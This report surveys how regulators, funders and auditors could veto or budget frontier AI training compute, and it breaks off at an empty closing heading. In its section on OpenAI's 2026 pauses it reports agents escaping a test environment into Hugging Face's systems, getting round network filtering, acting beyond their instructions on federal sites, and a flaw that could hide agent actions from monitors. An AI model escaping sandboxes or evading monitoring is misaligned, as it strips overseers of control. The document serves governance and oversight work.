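# Outside Control of Frontier AI Training Compute: Vetoes and Funding Conditions

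## What it means for an outsider to control a developer's training compute

An AI model starts as a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, which produce nothing useful until training adjusts them. During training, a computer passes text, images or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what the developer wants, changes the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total computation this takes is the model's training compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train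 models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

One modern chip would need well over a thousand years to train GPT-4, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster. A cluster is any amount of computing hardware that works as a single system. Developers usually keep it in one large data centre because distance slows the traffic between chips. A training run is one continuous use of a cluster to train or further train a model, and producing a finished model generally takes several runs. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model general patterns from a huge body of data. Later runs refine the model, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts.

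Developers often depend on others for the chips, buildings and money behind a training run, which can give outsiders two forms of control. An outsider holds a veto if it can prevent or halt a training run and the developer cannot override that decision alone. The power of the purse is control through granting, withholding or earmarking money or computing time. A regulator would hold a veto if a developer needed its licence before training. A lender that can refuse the next instalment of a loan has the power of the purse, and so does a public body that donates computing time on condition that it is used for safety research.

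### Why compute and not data or algorithms

The case for controlling AI through hardware comes mainly from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identify three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute, all of which require skilled people. Data and algorithms are intangible, and anyone can copy them at almost no cost without depriving other users of them, so a rule against possessing them is very hard to enforce. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues attribute to them four properties useful for governance.

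Compute is detectable because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. It is excludable because the owner of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and measure, report and verify the operations they perform. Its supply is also concentrated, with a handful of companies designing the chips, manufacturing them and building the machines that print their circuits. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, which Belfield compares with the 6 to 59 manufacturers of each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list.

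These properties help different outsiders. Concentrated supply gives leverage to anyone who can influence a chip sale, but most of that leverage is gone once the developer has the chips in its own building. Excludability gives leverage to the owner of a data centre for as long as the developer is a tenant. Detectability helps governments most, but detecting a data centre from its power consumption does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

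The argument also assumes, as Belfield openly states, that the most capable models will continue to need the most compute. It would be much weaker if scaling stopped improving models, or if developers learned to spread a training run thinly over many sites. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models could be dangerous at small scale, and they disagree among themselves about which compute controls, if any, are desirable. Still, the physical facts make it easier for an outsider to gain some control over the largest companies' largest training runs, and a calculation shows roughly how much.

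### A training run in numbers

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, at $2 per chip per hour, for a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but assume it averages 40% of that, because chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. These are round figures for illustration.

- Speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
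- Length of the run: 5×10²⁶ ÷ 4×10¹⁹ = 1.25×10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.
- Cost: 100,000 chips × 3,472 hours × $2 = about $0.7 billion.

The rent comes to $4.8 million a day. The same cluster would finish a GPT-4-sized run in under six days. On the 29th day it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that several governments have used for extra scrutiny. At 30% utilisation the run would last 193 days and cost over $0.9 billion. At the original utilisation, doubling the number of chips would halve the time to about 72 days and leave the total rent unchanged, but an inspector who visits every three months could then miss the whole run.

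An outsider could step in before a training run starts, when refusal costs the least because the developer has spent nothing on the run. The developer has also settled the size of the run by then, because the size determines the budget. Belfield suggests that advance notice to government could grow into a duty to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and in time into pre-approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. But there is no new model to test yet, so the outsider has to rely on a forecast that uses the planned amount of compute to estimate what the model will be able to do.

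Evaluators have more evidence once the run is under way, because developers save copies of the weights at intervals that can be tested as the model improves. A developer can also restart from the last copy, so a halt wastes little of the work already done. A two-week halt would still cost about $67 million in rent if all the chips stood idle. By day 60, however, the run would already have used about 2×10²⁶ FLOP, ten times GPT-4's total, and if it were halted then, the developer would still have the partly trained model.

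A funder's remaining chance to intervene is to refuse the next payment. If rent is due every 30 days, the developer faces five bills, four of them for about $144 million each. A funder who learns something alarming on day 35 can refuse to cover the bill on day 60, but the run continues until then. If the developer owns its chips or has paid in advance, there may be no bill to refuse.

How much the delay matters depends on why someone wants to stop the training. Withholding a monthly payment may be quick enough to prevent the development of a more capable model, which happens over weeks. But a model that is misbehaving during training has to be stopped within minutes or hours, because it can do damage outside the cluster well before the next payment is due. This is especially true in RL, where models write and run programs as part of their training.

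### Four powers and a test

Proposals for outside oversight often fail to distinguish between powers of very different strength. The weakest is the right to be notified. A developer that must tell a government about a planned run loses some secrecy but can still act as it chooses. A power to inspect is stronger because the outsider can check what the developer reports, though someone else must still act on any violation the inspector finds. Belfield describes auditors who receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and inspectors who confirm that nobody has tampered with the chips.

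An outsider who withholds resources from a developer is using the power of the purse. Belfield proposes a strong form of this power, in which governments would let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submitted to oversight. The power tends to be weaker in private hands, since a developer that loses one landlord or lender may find another. A prohibition applies to the training run itself, whichever supplier the developer uses. But it works only if somebody can enforce it, which in practice may mean ordering a data-centre owner to switch off the developer's access. A veto over training will therefore often depend on the excludability of chips (the ability to deny a developer their use) as much as the power of the purse does.

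None of these powers amounts to control simply because it appears in a statute or a contract. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, separate technical control, which exists if a system can in fact be stopped, from institutional control, which exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be. They add that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is no more than a claim. Their paper is an argument for reform and not a survey of developers, but the distinction is sound, and it yields four questions to put to any outsider who is supposed to control a developer's compute:

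1. Does the outsider have the information to know that a run is planned or under way, and to judge it?
2. Does it have the authority, under a law or a contract, to say that the run must not start or must stop?
3. Does it have a working means of stopping, one that takes effect on the chips soon enough to matter?
4. Can the developer remove any of these, by dismissing the outsider, rewriting the rule or moving the work elsewhere?

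Full control requires a yes to the first three questions and a no to the last. The last is easy to overlook because an arrangement that the developer can cancel may work well until it is needed. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios recalled in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It needed no outsider's consent because the commitment was its own policy.

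### OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted major training runs twice in 2026, showing that a frontier developer could and would do so. In July, agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release, while staff hardened the research environments and extended the monitoring. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold at that date. The halt was selective, since smaller runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also stressed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, with some smaller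 experimental runs still held back.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. According to the company's report, quoted by IANS in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also said that it would not resume training the model involved. The Los Angeles Times reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The two accounts are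 compatible, but OpenAI attributed the pause to the network gap in its own report.

Both pauses are over. The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, which the company counts as eleven days after the pause began. The company evidently counts from the day of the incident. The public did not hear of the wider pause until around 25 September, and OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened.

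OpenAI made the decision in each case. It has presented the first halt, which the Los Angeles Times dates to July, as fulfilling its own commitment to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough. Its statement of 18 August does not name a person or board that made the decision. The federal government only received information. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration". According to the Los Angeles Times, President Trump told reporters after the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". None of these reports mentions an order from a regulator, a refusal by a chip supplier or a condition set by an investor.

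Outside pressure may well have caused the pauses or made them longer, though the published record is not enough to settle this. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing the industry to slow down, and the break-in at Hugging Face was public knowledge. But OpenAI chose which runs to stop, wrote the conditions for restarting them and judged for itself when it had met those conditions, so the pressure did not give outsiders a say over the terms.

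The closest thing to an outside check came from two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, which had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and training had by then been running again for three weeks. The evaluators could inspect OpenAI's systems, but these events suggest they had no power to delay the restart.

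The September incident also showed that a developer may lack a working way to stop its own runs. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as the company had expected it to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after some confusion over whether they should. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes the remedy, a central system called Control Room. Each research job has an identity number, and the software that generates the model's output must check with Control Room before it proceeds. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can no longer generate output, even if it does not respond to the order. As described, the system suits RL and evaluations, where models generate output all the time, but it is less clear that it would stop pretraining,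 which does not depend on generating output. Control Room belongs to OpenAI, and an outsider with a veto would want a similar system of its own.

By late November neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. OpenAI had released new models on 17 November, and employees of both companies said debate continued over whether to interrupt the training of still more advanced ones, as Exame reported in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for the industry to slow down, said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), he said that no safety incident had forced the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its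 progress on safety by January. Anthropic had agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, but the company still decided when pretraining would begin.

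## Measuring what the compute is used for

Anthropic says it has postponed pretraining its next model until January, but outsiders have little means of checking. They can see when a company releases a model, but not which of its chips are training the next one. Anyone who held a veto over that training run would have the same difficulty, since an outsider cannot forbid a run it does not know about. A funder who donates computing time for safety research also needs some way of knowing that the developer did not use it to train a more capable model.

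Existing rules mostly rely on figures that developers report themselves. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined the compute rules of the European Union and the United States, along with Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and found that none of the three had an independent technical way to verify those figures.

A veto that applies above a compute threshold needs a total for each model, covering every run that went into it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project spends upstream of the final system, so that a developer could not stay under a threshold by dividing one model's training into several smaller runs. The paper also points out that policymakers may prefer to regulate a developer or a family of models, because two models may differ by only a little extra training. A budget instead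 needs a total for each period, such as a month, showing how much computing time went to each purpose. Both totals come from the same record of what every chip was doing and when.

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), nearly every restriction short of switching the chips off depends on a record of what the compute is used for. For example, a rule might bar a company from using its newest models in its own research for some months. The rule doesn't mention compute, but the company could break it on chips that the auditors do not watch. An auditor therefore has to establish that the chips within view are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using any others.

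Lifland also wants the record to cover experiments as well as large training runs. If a rule delays only the large runs, researchers can keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, and capabilities may jump when the runs resume. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, would prefer to slow AI development by restricting companies' internal use of new models rather than their compute. Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) that a cap on compute is about as good or slightly better, and that a combination would be best. By Lifland's reasoning, even Hubinger's rule would need a trusted account of compute.

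### A ledger of every workload

Lifland and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants frontier companies to slow down. In November 2026, the group's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that companies log, classify and publish how they use all their compute, and that an independent auditor verify the record.

A company would start with a database of every workload, meaning any job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, chip type and time window. For research, the entry also lists the owner and links to the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, which means running a trained model, it lists the account, the model, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and whether the output is used to train another model. The company also keeps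 a transcript, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company does not store the customer's text. Without a transcript, an auditor can count the tokens but cannot read them to see what the work was for.

The entries then need a common unit, because a new chip does more work per hour than an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest the H100-equivalent. If a newer chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour as an H100, 96,000 hours on it count as 240,000 H100-equivalent hours. But a chip's advantage depends on the task, so companies have some room to choose a ratio that suits them. If a company spends half its chip-hours on new chips, all doing capabilities work, and half on H100s that serve customers, capabilities take 71% of its compute at a ratio of 2.5 and 67% at a ratio of 2. Under the plan, companies publish their ratios, so others can at least dispute them.

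Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capabilities compute from the rest. Dean and Larsen define this category broadly, as compute used for any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experimenting on algorithms and data, producing training data, training models, and using models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot gain much capability from compute it has placed outside the category.

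That condition is hard to check. The AI Futures Project had acknowledged in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that regulators would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, because most projects mix the two and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. It suggested making companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety work. A company that counted capabilities research as safety work would then pay for the computing time and share the benefit with its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid using the company's production code because it would leak, which would make their results less relevant to the models that matter.

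The company also estimates how much of its compute stood idle, counting spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the proposal, also shows how the same company would divide its compute after a deliberate slowdown. The table applies both allocations to a developer with one million H100-equivalents, which has 336 million chip-hours available in two weeks (1 million chips × 24 hours × 14 days).

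| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% (215 million chip-hours) | 19% (64 million) |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% (7 million) | 1% (3 million) |
| Other service to customers | 19% (64 million) | 51% (171 million) |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% (13 million) | 11% (37 million) |
| R&D with little effect on capabilities | 4% (13 million) | 11% (37 million) |
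| Idle | 7% (24 million) | 7% (24 million) |

If customer use that feeds back into training counts as capabilities compute, the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. This would slow a developer considerably but would not prevent any particular training run. A developer with a million chips could still use 200,000 of them for capabilities, and at 40% utilisation those would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days.

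Larsen and Dean expect very rapid progress once AI systems take over AI research, and estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay that progress by a year. They call the estimate rough, say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan, and doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. IFP, a think tank, has proposed moving resources in a similar way, but only once automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. The ledger would still need to be working before then, or nobody could tell whether the company had moved the resources.

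### Publication and audit

Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies might publish their allocation every two weeks, along with their methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. They would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capabilities actually went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample would include none of that work is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This calculation assumes that readers can recognise capabilities work from a description, and the sample cannot include projects that the company never logged.

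The disclosure would first appear in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers. Dean and Larsen want to move it as soon as possible into financial filings, or under a law with enough force to deter cheating. The maximum penalty for violating SB 53 is $1 million, which is small next to the roughly $670 million it costs to run a million chips for two weeks at $2 per chip-hour. Dean and Larsen expect real liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures personally. They concede that executives could still lie, that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge, and that a company could arrange its work to make the reported number look better without lying outright.

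Dean and Larsen do not think the basic auditing procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have those reasons.

Whether 6% is small depends on what it is 6% of. If it is a share of all compute, the million-chip developer's fortnight works out as follows:

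- Uncertain computing time: 336 million × 0.06 = 20.2 million chip-hours.
- Training it could support: 20.2 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.9×10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than GPT-4's total and almost three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It amounts to 60,000 chips running continuously, which would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days if they went undetected.

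The error would be much smaller if the 6% applied only to capabilities compute. If capabilities work used 20% of the compute, the error would be 4 million chip-hours, or 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. But the threshold applies to a model's whole training, and the disclosure covers only two weeks. Using 4 million chip-hours in two weeks takes about 12,000 chips, which would cross the threshold in 24 days.

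An error of either size does not necessarily hide a training run. Honest mistakes would probably be scattered over thousands of small jobs, which nobody could use to train a frontier model, but a developer that wanted to hide a run would put all the missing chip-hours into it. This makes the audit much more useful for a budget than for a veto. A funder could easily tell 66% from 20% despite an error of six percentage points, but a regulator could not rule out a forbidden run at a company of this size.

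### Evidence from outside the developer's log

A developer that rents its chips leaves a second set of records with the compute provider. Providers already track chip-hours, chip types, the connections between chips, power draw and network traffic, mainly for billing and fraud detection. An auditor who compares the provider's total with the developer's can find rented hours that are missing from the developer's log. Ansari rates these records as deployable now, on a scale that runs down to speculative. But each provider has records only of its own customers, although checks on customers' identities could help to link accounts. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to supply a second set.

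The same measurements can show what kind of work a cluster is doing. Training tends to keep chips busy for long periods and produce heavy traffic between them, patterns that a classifier can learn. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But this was in a cooperative setting, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against a developer that disguises training as something else. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads the work over several providers. Errors would matter at the frontier even if the developer disguised nothing, because misclassifying 5% of the example developer's chip-hours would make the auditor wrong about 17 million of them.

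Dean and Larsen's ledger separates capabilities work from other work, which is different from separating training from inference. In RL, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which is inference, while a safety researcher may have to train a model to study it. Even a perfect training detector would therefore miss part of the capabilities work and flag some of the safety work, so auditors would still need access to the code and the people who wrote it.

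Power metering is simpler and harder for a developer to avoid. Facilities already meter their electricity, and large training runs draw high power steadily for weeks. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need several hundred times that. Ansari considers power metering ready for coarse detection, but notes that it cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation, and that no published study gives its rate of false alarms. Power metering is better suited to checking the idle share. In the example, the developer reports 24 million idle chip-hours, which is more than the whole 6% error. If those chips were secretly training, they would draw far more power than if they were switched off.

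*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) applies this idea to individual chips. It examines whether the electric current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip AI developers mostly use, matches the developer's declared work. The method is attractive because it does not depend on software that the developer controls. But the auditor needs reliable reference recordings of permitted work and assurance that nobody has tampered with the monitor. With a million chips, false alarms would also have to be extremely rare. If each chip produced one reading a minute and only one honest reading in 100,000 set off the alarm, auditors would face about 200,000 false alarms every fortnight.

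Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters for FLOP and data traffic, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a hostile operator because firmware can access them. Tamper-resistant meters, which could also enforce a usage limit, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Proving what ran

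A proof-of-training record links a finished model to the computation that produced it. The developer keeps saved copies of the weights, along with the code, the training data and the order in which the model received it. An auditor then picks a stretch between two saved copies at random, reruns it and compares the result with the later copy. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, but small rounding differences between chips mean that the results may not match exactly even when the record is accurate. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. A successful proof would establish only that the declared training took place, so the auditor would still have to rule out other training elsewhere.

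Proofs for inference are further along. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, but producing proofs takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary inference. At that rate, proving one request in a thousand would add 7 to 9% to the cost of serving customers. An auditor could use such spot checks to confirm that logged replies came from the named model, but could not use them to tell whether a customer or the company's own researchers had requested the replies.

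Auditors also need to check records that developers have good reason to keep secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes devices called network taps, which would capture evidence of what a cluster is running. The developer would store this evidence and give the auditor only a signed hash, a short code that would no longer match the evidence if anyone altered it. The auditor could later demand a random part of the evidence, which the developer would have to load into a secure computer that both sides trust. That computer would reveal only an answer in an agreed format. The web version includes further defences, such as isolating the cluster from outside networks, repeating parts of the computation on several machines and accounting for the resources used.

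In attestation, a chip's hardware signs a report about what it is or what it has run. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes Lucid Computing, which is building software for the protected area of an AI chip that would give outsiders a yes-or-no answer on whether the chip is running a particular model or training one. In August, OPAQUE (2026), a security company, announced TRACE, an open format that it developed with AMD, Intel and others for signed records of which software ran and which policies applied. The announcement is a vendor's press release aimed mainly at businesses that run AI agents, but a common format would spare auditors from interpreting a different kind of record for each make of chip.

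Attesting to a single chip is of limited use because a frontier training run needs many thousands of them. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, extends this kind of hardware protection across the whole rack, including the links between the chips. This is a step towards an attested account of an entire training run, but a run on 100,000 chips would fill nearly 1,400 such racks, and an auditor would have to tie the reports from all of them to one job and make sure that none was missing.

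All these methods work only on chips that the auditor knows about. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare them with sales records, which is easier because there are few chip suppliers. They can also interview staff. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the company. Free Times reports that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, want several layers of verification, including network monitoring, interviews and intelligence surveillance, because on-chip software cannot reveal an undeclared data centre.

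### How much assurance an audit gives

Opinions differ on how ready these tools are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things auditors could verify now or in the near future. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Both judgements can be right, because billing records and ordinary audits may be enough when the developer cooperates, but rival states would expect each other to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) adds that agreements between states may be politically feasible only if each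 can tell whether the others are complying.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) offer a scale for this difference, with four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 covers audits of particular systems over a limited time, and AAL-4 requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company set out to deceive the auditor. The scale is for safety and security claims in general, but it fits compute accounting well. An auditor who samples a developer's own log for two weeks is near the bottom, while Dean and Larsen, for their 6% figure, assume resistance to cheating that belongs near the top.

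One of the lower levels may be enough for a funder who decides every few months whether to renew a grant of computing time. Vetoing individual runs requires more, partly because of the risk of deception and partly because of timing. On 200,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about as long as the interval between Dean and Larsen's disclosures, so an outsider who waited for the published figures might learn of the run only after it had finished. To stop the run, the outsider would need to see the log while the company was still writing it.

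## Regulators' legal powers to approve or stop a training run

A regulator that could read a developer's compute log in real time would still need legal authority to stop a training run. A legislature can require developers to get a licence before training, or it can let them train without one and give an official the power to order a halt. The choice matters most when the regulator is unsure, because a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one that doesn't can keep training. No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a licence to train an AI model. The American government's most forceful intervention so far, in June 2026, blocked access to models that Anthropic had already finished.

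### How a licence to train would work

Under Belfield's scheme, advance notice grows into pre-approval, and access to chips depends on compliance. The scheme leaves much of the procedure open, but existing laws and proposals suggest how to specify it. The earlier example, in which a developer plans a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 rented H100s, can illustrate this.

The developer would first check whether it needs a licence. Belfield favours a compute threshold because governments often learn what a model can do only after training, whereas the developer knows the planned compute beforehand. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the example run would use five times that much. Only a few companies could exceed the threshold, and Belfield expects them to do so once or twice a year. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, calls compute a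 screening tool, not a definition of risk. A developer can plan a run that stays just under the threshold, and refinements after pretraining that use little compute can change what a model can do without exceeding it.

The application would describe the capabilities and risks the developer expects, its protections against theft, and its testing plans. Nuclear plant operators already submit safety cases of this kind. Independent assessors would then review the application, or third-party auditors would do the assessment themselves. Belfield thinks this adds little work, since developers already plan large runs carefully and assess the risks. That is plausible for the paperwork, but the regulator still has to judge a model that does not exist yet. It could get better evidence by approving the run in stages. The example developer might get permission for the first 10²⁶ FLOP, which it would use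 up on day 29, and then need a second approval after evaluators had tested the saved copy.

Waiting for a licence could be very expensive. American law gives the government up to 180 days to decide on a licence for a rocket launch, one of Belfield's precedents. That is longer than the whole 145-day training run. If the developer had already rented its chips and they sat idle, a 180-day wait would cost about $860 million, more than the run itself, and a 30-day wait would cost $144 million. The developer could avoid most of this cost by applying before the lease began or by using the chips for other work while it waited.

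The law would also have to settle what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. De Mooy, writing about reviews before a model's release, wants the developer to be free to proceed unless the government invokes a specific legal power. If the same rule applied to training, a dangerous run could go ahead because an understaffed regulator hadn't reviewed it in time, but requiring explicit approval would let the regulator block every run by doing nothing. A legislature could reduce both problems by funding enough reviewers, although few people outside the frontier companies have the expertise.

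De Mooy proposes a closed list of outcomes that includes, besides approval and refusal, approval with conditions and a limited delay to gather more evidence. The regulator would give written reasons for each decision, tied to published standards. Conditions on a training run might include a ceiling on compute, a required level of security or tests at fixed points. Belfield adds a second check at release, when regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. A developer could therefore spend $0.7 billion on an approved run and still be unable to sell the model, which gives it a reason to raise problems early.

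De Mooy also wants developers to be able to appeal to a different government authority. An appeal over a training licence would have to be quick, because a two-year lawsuit would be useless to a developer whose competitors train a new model every few months.

Belfield proposes that the government halt any unlicensed training run. The government might also sanction the company and the data centre, depending on how culpable each was. The threat of losing access to chips would probably worry a developer more than a modest fine. But it would not stop a company that already had the chips for its current run, so the regulator would still need an enforceable order.

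### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In 2024, California nearly adopted SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have regulated training without requiring a permit. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of computing to train. Before starting training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to promptly carry out a full shutdown, including stopping the training itself.

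Under SB 1047, nobody would have approved the protocol in advance. If a developer broke the law, the state's attorney general could have sued and asked a court to order it to stop. A judge would therefore have held the veto, but only after a lawsuit, and the developer would have kept control of the switch. Requiring a working switch still has some value, because an inspector checking compliance with a law like SB 1047 might have discovered before September 2026 that OpenAI's automatic stop did not work as the company expected.

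Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), his federal agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them.

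### What the laws in force can reach

The EU AI Act contains the strongest powers now in force, but they apply to models on the EU market rather than to training runs. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The example run would pass that threshold on its third day, and its planners would have known months earlier. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require developers to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or recall it.

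The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission can make a model much less profitable by keeping it out of Europe, and a developer that expects this may decide not to train it. But if the developer is willing to give up European customers, or thinks it can fix the problem before release, the Commission cannot stop the run.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, refers to training but gives the state no power to halt it. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. A developer that broke a commitment in its framework to halt training in certain circumstances could face a fine. But it could change the framework first, as long as it published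 the change and a justification.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian approach and relies on disclosure and incident reports. The stricter version that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that restriction applied to release, not training. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with the Californian and New York laws as a closely related statute. It lists transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting as the subjects on which a federal bill would override such laws, and none of these involves permission to train a model.

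At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can examine them for cyber capabilities and other security risks. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the order expressly rules out creating any mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permit requirement. De Mooy explains that an executive order cannot create a new licensing regime unless Congress has already granted the power to do so.

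The order has nonetheless produced something that looks like a review system, but it has few of the features of a licence. The National Security Agency leads the group responsible for the framework, which the White House says it will keep secret. Developers cannot look up which capabilities trigger a review, when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end. At the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for the first two weeks. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have access under such arrangements, and the government has not published criteria for choosing them.

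### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

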